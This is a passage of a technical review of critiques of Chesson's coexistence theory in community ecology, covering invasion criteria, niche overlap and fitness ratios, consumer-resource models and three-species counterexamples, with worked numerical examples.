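# Critiques and reformulations of Chesson's coexistence framework

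## Chesson's test for whether two competitors can coexist

Modern coexistence theory is a framework in community ecology for explaining when competing species persist together. Peter Chesson developed it with colleagues from the early 1980s onward. Most ecologists know it through his 2000 review, *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*.

Chesson's test checks whether a species increases when it is very rare and its competitors are at their usual abundances. If every species passes, the theory predicts that they coexist. Chesson then splits a species' ability to recover into two parts. The niche difference measures how much more strongly species limit themselves than they limit each other. The fitness difference measures how far one species outcompetes another overall. Competitors coexist when the niche difference is large enough to offset the fitness difference.

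Ecologists still disagree about what this split means, and several groups have tried to repair or replace it. The mathematics doesn't depend on the competitors being plants or animals, so the disagreement also bears on the more speculative question of whether humans could persist among many AI competitors.

### The competition model

The two-species version of the theory starts from the Lotka–Volterra competition model, which describes how the abundances N1 and N2 of two competitors change over time:

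(1/N1) · dN1/dt = r1 (1 − a11·N1 − a12·N2)

(1/N2) · dN2/dt = r2 (1 − a21·N1 − a22·N2)

The left side of each line is a per capita growth rate, the average individual's contribution to the growth of its population. On the right, r1 is the intrinsic growth rate of species 1, its per capita growth rate when no competitors of either species are present. Each unit of species 1 removes a fraction a11 of r1, and each unit of species 2 removes a fraction a12. These fractions are called competition coefficients. The first index marks the species affected and the second marks the species causing the effect, so a12 is the effect of species 2 on species 1. Some authors prefer absolute coefficients, α12 = r1·a12, which give the growth lost instead of the fraction lost.

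If species 2 is absent, species 1 grows until 1 − a11·N1 reaches zero, at an abundance of 1/a11, so stronger self-limitation leads to a smaller population.

Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, derive the plain sum of competitive effects as an approximation. They start from a growth rate that may depend on the abundances in any way, and keep only the linear terms of its expansion around an equilibrium. They compare this to elasticity theory in physics, which describes a complicated material by its response to small pushes. The coefficients depend on the equilibrium chosen for the expansion, and can take other values when a different set of species is present. The coefficients also reflect only the effects of competition, not its mechanism, so two plants that shade each other might have the same four coefficients as two plants that draw down the same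 soil nitrogen.

### Invasion and the four outcomes

The invasion growth rate of a species is its average per capita growth rate when it is very rare and the other species are residents, settled at the abundances they reach without it. In *Chesson's coexistence theory*, Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) specify that "rare" means the invader is so scarce that it has no effect on its surroundings, but numerous enough that chance births and deaths don't decide its fate.

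For two species the calculation takes one line. Let species 2 be the resident, at abundance 1/a22, and set N1 to zero. The growth rate of species 1 becomes

R1 = r1 (1 − a12/a22)

and with the roles reversed

R2 = r2 (1 − a21/a11).

Species 1 can invade if a12 is below a22, and species 2 can invade if a21 is below a11. If both hold, each species increases when rare, which ecologists call mutual invasibility. Mutual invasibility therefore requires an individual of each species to reduce its own species' growth by a larger fraction than it reduces the other species' growth.

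The signs of R1 and R2 give four possible outcomes:

| a12 compared with a22 | a21 compared with a11 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| below | below | both species persist |
| below | above | species 1 excludes species 2 |
| above | below | species 2 excludes species 1 |
| above | above | priority effect: whichever species establishes first excludes the other |

In the last row, neither species can enter a community that the other already occupies. The model has an equilibrium with both species present, but it is unstable, so even a slight excess of one species leads to the loss of the other.

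The intrinsic growth rates have dropped out of the conditions because the coefficients are relative. In absolute coefficients they come back. As Cui and colleagues write it, the two species coexist when

α11/α21 > r1/r2 > α12/α22.

In this form, the competition coefficients set the range within which the ratio of intrinsic growth rates must fall for the two species to coexist. The structural approach, one of the proposed alternatives to Chesson's split, generalises this range to many species, where it is called the feasibility domain.

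For two Lotka–Volterra competitors, the invasion test predicts coexistence if and only if both persist from any starting abundances above zero. Outside that model it can fail, even with two species. Barabás and colleagues take two competitors that each need a minimum population to grow at all, as happens when individuals at low density can't find mates (an Allee effect). With a threshold of 0.5, a maximum abundance of 2 and weak competition between them, neither species can grow from rarity, so both fail the test. Yet if both start out common, they coexist indefinitely. Conversely, in another of their models, a rare mutant invades, drives the resident toward extinction, and then dies out because it can't survive without the resident. Both examples depend on growth that improves with density, so they don't count against the test for ordinary competitors, but they show that the ability to invade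 is neither necessary nor sufficient for persistence.

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

So far the test needs no niches and no fitness. Chesson's contribution was to rewrite it in terms of two quantities that seemed to have a biological meaning of their own. In the notation of Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, they are

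ρ = √( a12·a21 / (a11·a22) )

κ1/κ2 = √( a21·a22 / (a12·a11) ).

The niche overlap is ρ, and the niche difference is 1 − ρ. The fitness ratio is κ1/κ2, and the fitness difference is how far this ratio is from 1.

Grouping the coefficients into two ratios makes the formulas easier to interpret. The first, u = a12/a22, is the harm that species 2 does to species 1 relative to the harm it does to itself. The second, v = a21/a11, is the same comparison for species 1. Then ρ is their geometric mean, √(u·v), so it measures the average strength of competition between the species relative to competition within them. The fitness ratio, κ1/κ2 = √(v/u), measures how unequal u and v are. If v is greater than u, the fitness ratio is above 1 and species 1 has the advantage.

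Coexistence required u and v both to be below 1. Multiplying and dividing the two definitions gives

v = ρ · (κ1/κ2) and u = ρ / (κ1/κ2).

The condition v < 1 becomes κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ, and u < 1 becomes κ1/κ2 > ρ. Together they are the coexistence inequality:

ρ < κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ.

John Vandermeer had derived an equivalent condition by 1975, so the mathematics was not new in 2000, but its interpretation in terms of overlap and fitness ratios caught on. When the overlap, ρ, is small, two species can coexist across a wide range of fitness ratios. The range narrows as ρ approaches 1, and at ρ = 1 only a ratio of exactly 1 remains. This is neutrality, where the species are interchangeable as competitors and neither tends to recover when rare. If ρ exceeds 1, the bounds of the range swap, and fitness ratios between 1/ρ and ρ produce a priority effect.

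Chesson called mechanisms that increase the niche difference stabilizing and mechanisms that reduce the fitness difference equalizing. Under the inequality, even species with a fitness ratio of 1 can coexist only if ρ is below 1. Chesson's abstract therefore describes stabilizing mechanisms as essential and equalizing ones as only helpful, because they reduce the fitness difference that stabilization has to overcome.

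### A worked example

Suppose both species limit themselves equally, with a11 = a22 = 1, and let a12 = 0.8 and a21 = 0.5. Species 2 is the stronger competitor because it reduces species 1's growth more than species 1 reduces its growth. The niche overlap is √(0.8 × 0.5), about 0.63, and the fitness ratio is √(0.5/0.8), about 0.79. This ratio falls within the permitted range of 0.63 to 1.58, so both species persist. Setting both growth rates to zero gives abundances of about 0.33 for species 1 and 0.83 for species 2, compared with 1 for either species alone.

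Now suppose that species 2 becomes more harmful to species 1, so that a12 rises to 1.2 while nothing else changes. The overlap rises to √0.6, about 0.77, and the fitness ratio falls to √(0.5/1.2), about 0.65. The ratio is now below the bottom of the range, so species 1 is lost.

| | a12 = 0.8 | a12 = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Niche overlap ρ | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Fitness ratio κ1/κ2 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Range that allows coexistence | 0.63 to 1.58 | 0.77 to 1.29 |
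| Outcome | both persist | species 2 alone |

In terms of invasion rates, species 1 disappeared because a12 rose above a22. That one change made the niches more similar and also increased species 1's competitive disadvantage, so the split gives two explanations for the loss of species 1 and no obvious way to decide how much each contributed.

This is less damaging than it looks, because the overlap and the fitness ratio can vary independently. Any two numbers computed from the same four coefficients will tend to move together when one coefficient changes. But multiplying a12 and a21 by the same factor changes only the overlap, and multiplying one and dividing the other by the same factor changes only the fitness ratio. It remains open whether real changes, such as a new diet or a richer supply of some resource, ever affect the coefficients in such a balanced way. The coefficients alone can't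 settle this, because they don't describe the process that produced them.

### Chesson's second definition, for many species

The quantities ρ and κ1/κ2 are defined for pairs of species. For larger communities, Chesson defined stabilization differently. In the 2000 review it was a property of each species, but in a 2003 paper he made it a property of the whole community. Barabás and colleagues treat the 2003 version as current.

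It starts from the invasion growth rates Ri of all S species, each one taken in turn as the invader. Species differ in how much growth they lose for a given increase in competition, so one first divides each Ri by the species' sensitivity to competition, φi. The community's stabilization, A, is the mean of these scaled rates:

A = (1/S) · (R1/φ1 + R2/φ2 + … + RS/φS).

A species' fitness difference is its departure from that mean, Ri/φi − A. Its scaled invasion rate is the sum of A and this difference, so every species can invade exactly when A is large enough to make the sum positive for the species with the lowest fitness difference. A positive A is not sufficient. In an example from Barabás and colleagues, two species have scaled rates of 3 and −1, so the mean is 1, but the second species still can't invade.

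The worked example fits this scheme if we take each species' intrinsic growth rate as its sensitivity. With a12 = 0.8, the scaled rates are 0.2 and 0.5, so A is 0.35 and the fitness differences are −0.15 and +0.15. With a12 = 1.2, the rates are −0.2 and 0.5, A falls to 0.15, and the fitness differences widen to −0.35 and +0.35. Changing one coefficient again changes both parts, this time because each fitness difference is defined as a scaled rate minus A. The second definition always gives the same answer as ρ and κ1/κ2 about whether a pair coexists, but A differs from the niche difference (0.15 against 0.23 in the second case), and Song and colleagues prove that no choice of sensitivities makes the two schemes coincide.

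The invasion-rate version has the advantage of being more general. It covers environments that vary over time, where coexistence can come from the storage effect, in which species do well at different times, or from relative nonlinearity. *Coexistence by recruitment variation* (Yuan and Chesson, 2009) describes relative nonlinearity as species differing in their nonlinear responses to fluctuations in competition.

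### Why ecologists adopted it, and what critics object to

Field ecologists mostly adopted the pairwise version. By 2018, according to Barabás and colleagues, the 2000 review had more than 2,200 citations and the 2003 paper had about 50. The most common method in practice was the one based on the Lotka–Volterra equations, even among authors who cited the 2000 review for their concepts.

The test is appealing in practice because it needs only a few competition coefficients for each pair of species. Experimenters can estimate these in a short experiment by growing the species at different densities, alone and together, and then use the inequality to determine whether the two can coexist and why. The same formulas work, after some relabelling, for a standard model of annual plants, which are easy to sow and count within a single season.

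The method has given mixed results. In 2013, Anita Narwani and colleagues applied it to freshwater algae in laboratory vessels with a steady supply of nutrients. They found fitness ratios below 1.3 in all but one case and niche overlaps between 0.65 and 1.1, and they predicted coexistence for about half the species. In two studies of annual plants on Californian serpentine soils, Oscar Godoy, Nathan Kraft and others predicted that most pairs would not coexist. Barabás and colleagues think this prediction is extreme and suspect the method is at fault, partly because both studies estimated competition at a single time and place and so missed any coexistence that depends on differences between years or sites.

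Long-term field data also suggest that the quick experiments that made the framework popular can understate niche differences. Chengjin Chu and Peter Adler, in *Large niche differences emerge at the recruitment stage to stabilize grassland coexistence* (2015), fitted population models to data from five grassland and shrubland communities in western North America, where observers had mapped individual plants for between 13 and 40 years. They estimated niche differences by simulating invasions, and across 17 pairs of species the values ranged from 0.59 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. These are far larger than the niche differences in the algae, but the comparison is loose because the species, places and methods of calculation all differ, and because Chu and Adler looked only at common species that were already living together.

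Critics have raised two more basic objections. One is that results for pairs of species may not hold in larger communities. With two species, the resident community is a single species at a known abundance. With three or more, the residents may be unable to coexist once the invader is removed, which leaves no resident community in which to measure the invasion growth rate. The serpentine studies, for example, tested plants two at a time, although in the field each plant has many kinds of neighbour. Chesson (2018) concedes in *Updates on mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* that general multispecies settings are among the theory's major challenges.

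The other objection is that niche and fitness differences can't vary separately in nature, so it makes little sense to ask how much each contributes to coexistence. Many papers draw the two as perpendicular axes, with a stabilizing arrow along one and an equalizing arrow along the other, which suggests that a species could move along either axis alone. Chesson never claimed quite that much. He told Hari Sridhar, who interviewed him in September 2016, that he had not expected the stabilizing–equalizing distinction to take on "a life of its own", and that a single mechanism can be both, which he thinks readers often miss. But he has also made the stronger claim that niche overlap is independent of how well species are adapted to their environment. Testing that claim requires a model that derives the competition coefficients from how the species consume resources.

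## Two consumers of the same resources: niche and fitness differences change together

Robert MacArthur published such a model in 1970, and it inspired Chesson's definitions of niche overlap and the fitness ratio. Species in the model compete only by eating the same resources, so one species grows less when another has already eaten some of the supply. Song and colleagues used the model to test whether the niche difference and the fitness difference can change separately, as the usual diagram with perpendicular axes suggests.

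### From resources to competition coefficients

Suppose there are several resources, numbered k. Species i consumes resource k at a rate cik, each unit of the resource adds vk to growth, and the species dies at a rate mi. If Rk is the concentration of resource k, the per capita growth rate is

(1/Ni) · dNi/dt = Σk cik·vk·Rk − mi.

MacArthur assumed that resources respond much faster than consumers do, so their concentrations depend only on how many consumers are present at that moment:

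Rk = R0k − Σj cjk·Nj.

R0k is the level that the resource reaches when nothing eats it. Substituting the second equation into the first removes the resources and leaves

(1/Ni) · dNi/dt = ri − Σj αij·Nj,

with ri = Σk cik·vk·R0k − mi and αij = Σk cik·cjk·vk.

This is the Lotka–Volterra model in absolute coefficients. The intrinsic growth rate, ri, is what species i would gain from untouched resources, minus its mortality. The competition coefficient αij multiplies the two species' consumption rates for each resource and adds up the results, so it is large when both rely on the same resources. It is also symmetric, since α12 and α21 are the same sum. One species can therefore only have an advantage through its intrinsic growth rate or through how strongly it limits itself. The definitions of niche overlap and the fitness ratio become

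ρ = α12 / √(α11·α22)

κ1/κ2 = (r1/r2) · √(α22/α11).

Supply levels and mortality appear only in r1 and r2, so they affect the fitness ratio but not the overlap. Consumption rates appear in both formulas, so a change in diet will normally change both quantities.

### Two species on a line of resources

Song and colleagues then arrange the resources along a line, which could represent seeds from small to large. Each species consumes most at its preferred position, μ, and less on either side, following a bell curve of width σ that is the same for both species. The untouched supply is another bell curve, centred on zero, with width ω. With every v set to 1 and mortality set to zero, the formulas reduce to

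ρ = exp( −(μ1 − μ2)² / 4σ² )

κ1/κ2 = exp( −(μ1² − μ2²) / 2(σ² + ω²) ).

The overlap depends on the distance between the two preferences relative to the niche width. The fitness ratio depends on how far each preference lies from the peak of the supply, and it favours the species whose preference is closer. Both formulas contain μ1, μ2 and σ, and only ω appears in just one of them.

In this example, σ = 1, ω = 2 and μ1 = 1, and species 2 prefers resources at various distances beyond those species 1 prefers. The two species can coexist only if the fitness ratio stays below 1/ρ.

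| Preference of species 2 (μ2) | Niche difference (1 − ρ) | Fitness ratio (κ1/κ2) | Upper limit for coexistence (1/ρ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.000025 | 1.002 | 1.000025 | species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.0025 | 1.021 | 1.0025 | species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.061 | 1.133 | 1.064 | species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.430 | 1.690 | 1.755 | both persist |

At μ2 = 1.5, the overlap is about 0.94 and the fitness ratio is about 1.13, which is too high for coexistence. At μ2 = 2.5, the overlap falls to 0.57 and the ratio rises to 1.69, which is just low enough. When rare, species 2 shrinks at about 6% of its intrinsic rate in the first case and grows at about 4% of that rate in the second. Moving away from the peak of the supply makes species 2 less fit in Chesson's sense, but it also reduces the overlap enough for the species to persist.

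Taking logarithms of the coexistence inequality and cancelling the common factor gives the exact condition:

|μ1 − μ2| > 2σ²·|μ1 + μ2| / (σ² + ω²).

With these numbers, species 2 can coexist with species 1 only if its preference is above about 2.33 or below about 0.43. Between 1 and 2.33, species 1 excludes species 2. Between 0.43 and 1, species 2 is closer to the peak and excludes species 1.

Setting mortality to zero simplifies the formulas but makes the model less realistic. A population then stops growing only when the resources it eats average out to zero, and because every species eats a little of everything, some concentrations have to go negative. Zero mortality also gives a species a positive intrinsic growth rate even if it prefers resources far out on the tail of the supply, so when the supply is wider than the species' niches, as it is here, such a species persists. Neither problem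 affects the general formulas for ρ and κ1/κ2, which allow any mortality rate.

### Why very similar species cannot coexist

In the table, the trait difference falls by a factor of ten when μ2 moves from 1.1 to 1.01. The fitness difference also falls by a factor of about ten, from 0.021 to 0.002, but the niche difference falls by a factor of a hundred. So as the species become more alike, the niche difference shrinks relative to what they need to coexist.

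Song and colleagues show that this happens in a wide class of models. Suppose two species are identical and a trait of one changes by a small amount Δ. The change usually helps or harms that species in proportion to Δ, so the fitness ratio becomes about 1 + pΔ for some constant p. Identical species overlap as much as possible, and a smooth curve is flat at its maximum, so the same change lowers the overlap ρ in proportion to Δ², to about 1 − qΔ². Coexistence then requires pΔ < qΔ², or Δ > p/q.

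In MacArthur's model this becomes the paper's lower bound on similarity,

|μ1 − μ2| > 4|μ1|σ² / (σ² + ω²),

which is the exact condition above with μ1 + μ2 replaced by 2μ1, an approximation that suits very similar species. For the worked example it gives 0.8. The exact thresholds are 1.33 on the side away from the peak and 0.57 on the side towards it, so the approximation gives the right order of magnitude and hides the difference between the two directions.

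The bound disappears only if species 1 is exactly at the peak of the supply (μ1 = 0). A small move by species 2 then changes the fitness ratio by an amount that is also proportional to Δ². The exact condition reduces to ω > σ, so arbitrarily similar species can coexist if the supply is wider than their niches.

This matters for an argument that many ecologists had drawn from Chesson's inequality. Neutral theory, which Stephen Hubbell set out in 2001, treats species as equivalent competitors whose abundances drift at random. In 2007 Peter Adler and colleagues proposed that neutral coexistence and coexistence through niches are two ends of one continuum, because a very small niche difference is enough to stabilize two species that are nearly equal in fitness. A plot of overlap against fitness ratio appears to support this, since the region of coexistence tapers to a point at neutrality. On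 a plot of the two species' preferences, however, a band of exclusion separates the line where they are identical from the regions where they coexist, and the band closes only at the peak of the supply. A small trait difference usually produces a niche difference too small to stabilize even species of nearly equal fitness.

Barabás and colleagues find the same failure with Chesson's other definition, the community-wide one. For species that differ by δ in a single trait, they find that the fitness differences are proportional to δ and the stabilization, A, to δ².

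However, this conclusion assumes that the overlap changes smoothly with the trait, which Song and colleagues regard as a requirement of biological realism. It also concerns only a single trait. Two species with preferences of 1 and 1.1 could coexist if they also differed in something else, such as mortality, that happened to bring the fitness ratio within 0.25% of 1, but a small change in conditions would end their coexistence.

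Population size also matters, because chance births and deaths outweigh a slight competitive advantage in a small community. Song and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb that an advantage smaller than one divided by the effective community size has practically no effect. At μ2 = 1.01 the disadvantage is about 0.2%, so in a community of fewer than roughly 500 individuals the two species would behave as if neutral. Song and colleagues accept that this kind of continuum, which depends on chance, is easier to defend.

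### What "independent" means

The dispute over whether niche and fitness differences are independent is partly about what "independent" means. Song and colleagues quote Chesson's principle, from the supporting information to his 2018 review, that "the ρ's and κ's can be varied independently". They define ρ and κ1/κ2 as independent if some constraint on the model's parameters keeps ρ constant while κ1/κ2 varies freely, and another keeps κ1/κ2 constant while ρ varies freely. The two can meet this definition even if they have parameters in common.

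MacArthur's model comes close to meeting this definition, and Song and colleagues list the conditions under which only one of the two quantities changes. If the preferences stay fixed, the fitness ratio changes alone when ω changes and σ doesn't, and the overlap changes alone when σ and ω change but σ² + ω² stays the same. If the preferences move, the fitness ratio changes alone when the distance between them stays fixed, and the overlap changes alone when μ2² − μ1² stays fixed. Song and colleagues call these conditions "highly unique" and think that in nature all the parameters probably change at once, so they conclude that the two quantities are almost inevitably dependent.

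However, it is easier to change the fitness ratio alone than the overlap alone. Changing ω only requires a wider or narrower supply. In the worked example with μ2 = 1.5, widening the supply from ω = 2 to ω = 4 leaves the overlap at 0.94 and lowers the fitness ratio from 1.13 to 1.04. This purely equalizing change lets species 2 persist. Moving both preferences by the same amount is equivalent to moving the peak of the supply in the opposite direction, which is also an ordinary environmental change. Changing the overlap alone requires a coincidence, such as two species always staying equally far from the peak on opposite sides. Barabás and colleagues notice a similar imbalance in the community-wide version. They can imagine parameters that alter only the fitness differences, but a parameter that altered only A would have to shift every species' scaled invasion rate by exactly the same amount.

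Even when both quantities change, one may change much more than the other. If both species in the example, still with μ2 = 1.5 and ω = 2, narrow their niches from width 1 to 0.5, the overlap drops from 0.94 to 0.78 and the fitness ratio rises only from 1.13 to 1.16. The two quantities are dependent by the strict definition, but calling the change stabilizing would be nearly right, and species 2 survives. With a narrower supply, ω = 0.5, the overlap falls by the same amount, but the fitness ratio rises from 1.65 to 3.49, and species 2 does far worse than it did with wider niches. The same narrowing of niches can therefore help or harm coexistence, depending on the width of the supply.

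This supports Song and colleagues' most practical point, that ρ and κ1/κ2 alone are not enough to predict the effects of a change in the species. They also tried three hypothetical rules linking one species' preference to the other's and got three differently shaped paths across the diagram. Along one path, a growing niche difference first helped coexistence and then harmed it. They report similar problems in an asymmetric version of MacArthur's model and in David Tilman's model of resource competition.

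In *Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory*, Letten, Ke and Fukami (2017) give a more favourable account based on a general consumer–resource model. They compare Chesson's theory with a niche theory that describes a species by its requirements, the resource levels it needs to avoid decline, and its impacts, the way it depletes those resources. They find that changing the ratio in which resources are supplied is equalizing, and that changing the overlap between the species' impacts is stabilizing. Changing the overlap between their requirements may be both, but has no qualitative effect on coexistence.

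The result for supply agrees with the formulas above, where supply affects only the fitness ratio. MacArthur's model can't reproduce the other two results, because a single consumption rate determines both how fast a species depletes a resource and how much it gains from it, so requirements and impacts always change together. Whether a diet change is stabilizing, equalizing or both therefore depends partly on whether the model treats eating and benefiting as one trait or two. Even the result for supply depends on how one measures niche and fitness differences. In *Different measures of niche and fitness differences*, Spaak, Ke, Letten and colleagues applied four methods to the same simulated data and got conflicting results about how resource supply rates affect the two differences.

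Nobody disputes the mathematics so far. Chesson's principle is that some parameters change only one of the two quantities, and Song and colleagues agree. Their claim is about how often changes in nature are of this kind, which algebra can't settle. Field estimates haven't settled it either. Studies comparing many pairs of species tend to find only a weak correlation between overlap and fitness ratio, but Song and colleagues point out that strong dependence can also produce a weak correlation if it is positive for some pairs and negative for others. If so, the weak correlation isn't evidence for either side.

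Chesson's stronger claim, that niche overlap (ρ) has nothing to do with how well species are adapted to their environment, also depends on a definition, in this case of "adapted". If it means that a species' diet matches what the environment supplies, the claim is true, because the formula for ρ includes neither supply nor mortality, and the supply could shift away from both species without changing their overlap. But Song and colleagues object that a species' preferred resource and niche width are products of adaptation, and both appear in the formula. The claim is therefore false if "adapted" refers to the traits that evolve to match diet to supply.

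Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, admire the analysis but say that interdependence "does not serve as a legitimate critique" of Chesson's split between niche and fitness differences. They argue that scientific abstractions can depend on each other and still be meaningful, as ecology and evolution do. They add that ecologists have long known about the dependence. Niche overlap and the fitness ratio come from the same competition coefficients, several coefficients come from the same consumption rates, and the consumption rates all respond to conditions such as temperature. Perpendicular axes don't imply independence either, since people draw scatterplots to see how two variables are related.

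They are right that dependence alone is no reason to give up the two quantities. Their further point, that ecologists are unlikely to have been misled, is harder to accept. The argument for a continuum between niche and neutral coexistence assumed that the two quantities could be adjusted separately, and it fails when they can't be. Barabás and colleagues give other examples, including papers that discuss traits affecting only one of the quantities. They also cite a scheme that classifies communities as robust, dynamic, unstable or quasi-neutral according to the sizes of A and the fitness differences. Someone using this scheme to decide which communities need protection might not notice that the same intervention could change both quantities.

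### Why the pairwise and community-wide definitions don't match

Song and colleagues prove that Chesson's two definitions can't be made to coincide. In the community-wide scheme, a species' fitness difference is its scaled invasion rate minus the mean, A. With two species, these differences are always equal and opposite, so their ratio is always −1. The corresponding quantity in the pairwise scheme, κ1/κ2, is a ratio of positive numbers, so no choice of sensitivities to competition can make it −1.

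Stated like this, the proof is less surprising than it sounds. One scheme expresses fitness as a difference centred on zero and the other as a positive ratio, and nobody had much reason to expect the two to be equal. It is more informative to see how they convert into each other. With suitable scaling, Chesson gives

A = (1 − ρ)(κ1 + κ2)/2

for the stabilization, and (κ1 − κ2)(1 + ρ)/2 for the fitness difference of species 1. Species 2 has the same fitness difference with the opposite sign.

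Each community-wide quantity therefore depends on both of the pairwise ones. If ρ is 0.5, κ1 is 1 and κ2 is 0.6, then A is 0.40 and the fitness differences are +0.30 and −0.30. Raising κ2 to 0.8 while keeping the overlap the same is a purely equalizing change in the pairwise scheme. In the community-wide scheme, the fitness differences shrink to ±0.15, but A also rises to 0.45, so the change is partly stabilizing. A claim that a factor "stabilizes" a community is incomplete unless the author specifies the scheme.

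### Baselines and summary statistics

Calculating A for species that depend on several resources also requires choosing one limiting factor as the baseline for comparing fitness. Chesson's method scales the species' growth rates so that the effect of this factor cancels out. Barabás and colleagues work through a case with two consumers and two resources in which each consumer specializes on a different resource. If resource 1 is the baseline, species 1 has the fitness advantage and species 2 persists because of stabilization. If resource 2 is the baseline, these roles are reversed, even though the biology is the same.

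The same ambiguity can arise with a single resource that fluctuates. If one species' growth depends on the mean amount of the resource and another's depends on its variance, the mean and variance act as separate limiting factors, and either could serve as the baseline. Chesson always uses the mean because he developed the theory to find out what fluctuations add to a constant environment.

Barabás and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw. Species that coexist all have a long-term average growth rate of zero, so in an evolutionary sense they are equally fit. Asking which is the better competitor only makes sense after removing whatever stabilizes them, and with several resources there is no unique way to do that. This seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means that a common description of results, "species 1 is fitter, but species 2 survives thanks to its niche", can be an artefact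 of the chosen baseline. The pairwise fitness ratio doesn't have this problem, because the competition coefficients determine it completely.

Barabás and colleagues argue more broadly that A and the fitness differences are only summary statistics of the invasion growth rates. They contrast these statistics with the growth rate of a population that has young and old members, which ecologists can calculate from survival and birth rates and check by counting the population in successive years. Ecologists can obtain A only by averaging all the invasion growth rates. The claim that coexistence requires enough stabilization to overcome every fitness disadvantage therefore means only that every invasion growth rate must be positive.

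Similarly, ρ and κ1/κ2 contain exactly the same information as the ratios a12/a22 and a21/a11 from which they are calculated. Song and colleagues therefore prefer to call stabilization and equalization aggregated effects of what the species do, not causes of coexistence. They argue that when a species shifts its diet and survives, it survives because the shift lets the two populations regulate themselves more separately, and stabilization increases as a result. In 2022, Mark McPeek and Peter Abrams made the related objection that these quantities do not identify any biological mechanism.

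Summary statistics can still be useful. Barabás and colleagues compare A and the fitness differences to a country's gross domestic product and its Gini coefficient, which describe total income and inequality without explaining either. They cite a 2017 study in which Simon Stump, one of the review's authors, and Chesson examined a trade-off between competing well and resisting predators. By splitting its effect into two parts, Stump and Chesson showed that the trade-off mainly changed the fitness differences, so it influenced which species won and did little to help rare species recover. The raw invasion rates would have contained the same information, but less obviously. Other summaries may suit other purposes better, and Barabás and colleagues suggest that for conservation, the invasion growth rate of the rarest species may matter more than the community's average.

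Johnson and Hastings agree that A and the fitness differences are "just summary statistics", and they object to the pairwise version for other reasons. They dislike the name "fitness ratio" because ecologists already use "fitness" for the growth rate of a rare species, which is different from κ1/κ2. Chesson defends the name on the grounds that κ predicts which species would win in a hypothetical world where all of them experienced competition identically. Johnson and Hastings reply that constructing this world requires parameters that nobody could estimate from data. They see a more serious problem in the pairwise method working only in models resembling Lotka–Volterra. Their main objection is that the method is restricted to two species. With three or more, one can still define versions of ρ and κ1/κ2, but no simple inequality between them determines whether the species coexist.

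## Three competitors: when pairwise results give the wrong answer

The invasion test doesn't require an inequality between ρ and κ1/κ2, so ecologists can use it on any number of species. Chesson used it in 2018 to derive a many-species version of his coexistence inequality. Song and colleagues object that the new inequality is a condition for invasion, not for coexistence. The two-species examples of that mismatch depended on growth that improves with density. With three species, the mismatch can also occur among ordinary competitors, because when one species is removed, the others may not settle into the community that the test assumes.

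### A community that fails the test but persists

Barabás and colleagues give a Lotka–Volterra example with three species. In absolute coefficients, the per capita growth rate of species i is ri − αi1·N1 − αi2·N2 − αi3·N3, with these values:

| | Intrinsic growth rate | Effect of species 1 | Effect of species 2 | Effect of species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On species 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| On species 2 | 0.61 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
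| On species 3 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

Setting all three growth rates to zero gives equilibrium abundances of about 0.05, 0.15 and 0.28. This equilibrium is only weakly stable. After a small disturbance, the abundances oscillate around it with a period of about 400 time units, and the oscillations take over 1,000 units to shrink by two-thirds. For comparison, any of these species would double in less than two units if it were alone and rare.

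To test species 1, we remove it. Species 2 and 3 then have an equilibrium at abundances of 0.40 and 0.14. (Barabás and colleagues print 0.2 and 0.28, which would be right if the growth rate of species 2 were 0.62 instead of 0.61. The error doesn't affect their argument.) This equilibrium is unstable. The effects of species 2 and 3 on each other multiply to 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, and their effects on themselves multiply to 1, so the niche overlap is just above 1 and the pair has a priority effect. If species 2 wins, it settles at 0.61, and species 1, when rare, then grows at 0.55 − 1.1 × 0.61, or about −0.12. Species 1 fails the test, although it persists in the full community.

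Species 3 fails too, because without it species 2 excludes species 1 and again ends up alone. Only species 2 passes. Testing the species two at a time gives these growth rates:

| Pair | First species when rare | Second species when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.121 | +0.170 | species 2 excludes species 1 |
| 1 and 3 | +0.046 | +0.035 | both persist |
| 2 and 3 | −0.020 | −0.007 | priority effect |

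Only one of the three pairs coexists, so an ecologist with nothing but these results would not expect the trio to persist.

The three species can assemble if species 3 outcompetes species 2. Species 1 can then invade species 3, the two settle at abundances of about 0.29 and 0.22, and species 2 can invade them at a rate of 0.05. Barabás and colleagues report that species 1 grows from arbitrarily low abundance and coexists with the other two from a wide range of starting points, as long as species 3 is not completely absent. This condition is a little too weak, because species 2 alone, at an abundance of 0.61, is a second stable state that neither of the others can invade when rare. A few individuals of species 3 are therefore not always enough.

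Species 1 matters because it changes how species 2 affects species 3. Suppose that species 1 always adjusts to the other two, so that N1 = 0.55 − 1.1·N2 − 1.2·N3. Substituting this into the growth rate of species 3 gives

0.035 + 0.07·N2 − 0.16·N3.

The coefficient of N2 is now positive. Each unit of species 2 directly reduces species 3's growth by 0.7, but it also displaces 1.1 units of species 1, each of which was reducing that growth by another 0.7. Species 3 therefore regains 0.77, a net gain of 0.07. Ecologists call an influence that passes through another species an indirect effect. Removing species 1 for the test also removes this indirect effect, and the direct harm is then enough to prevent the remaining pair from coexisting.

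The equilibrium is also very sensitive to the growth rate of species 2. Raising that rate to 0.62 reduces the abundance of species 1 in the trio from 0.051 to 0.005. Species 3 increases slightly, from 0.282 to 0.295, even though one of its competitors now grows faster.

### A community that passes the test but falls apart

The test can also fail in the opposite direction. In rock–paper–scissors competition, which ecologists call intransitive, each species excludes one competitor and loses to the other. Robert May and Warren Leonard analysed this case in 1975.

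In a simple version, every species has an intrinsic growth rate of 1 and limits itself with strength 1. Competition from the species it beats has strength x, less than 1, and competition from the species that beats it has strength y, greater than 1. If we remove rock, scissors exclude paper and settle at an abundance of 1. Rock can then invade at rate 1 − x, which is positive. By symmetry, all three species pass the test.

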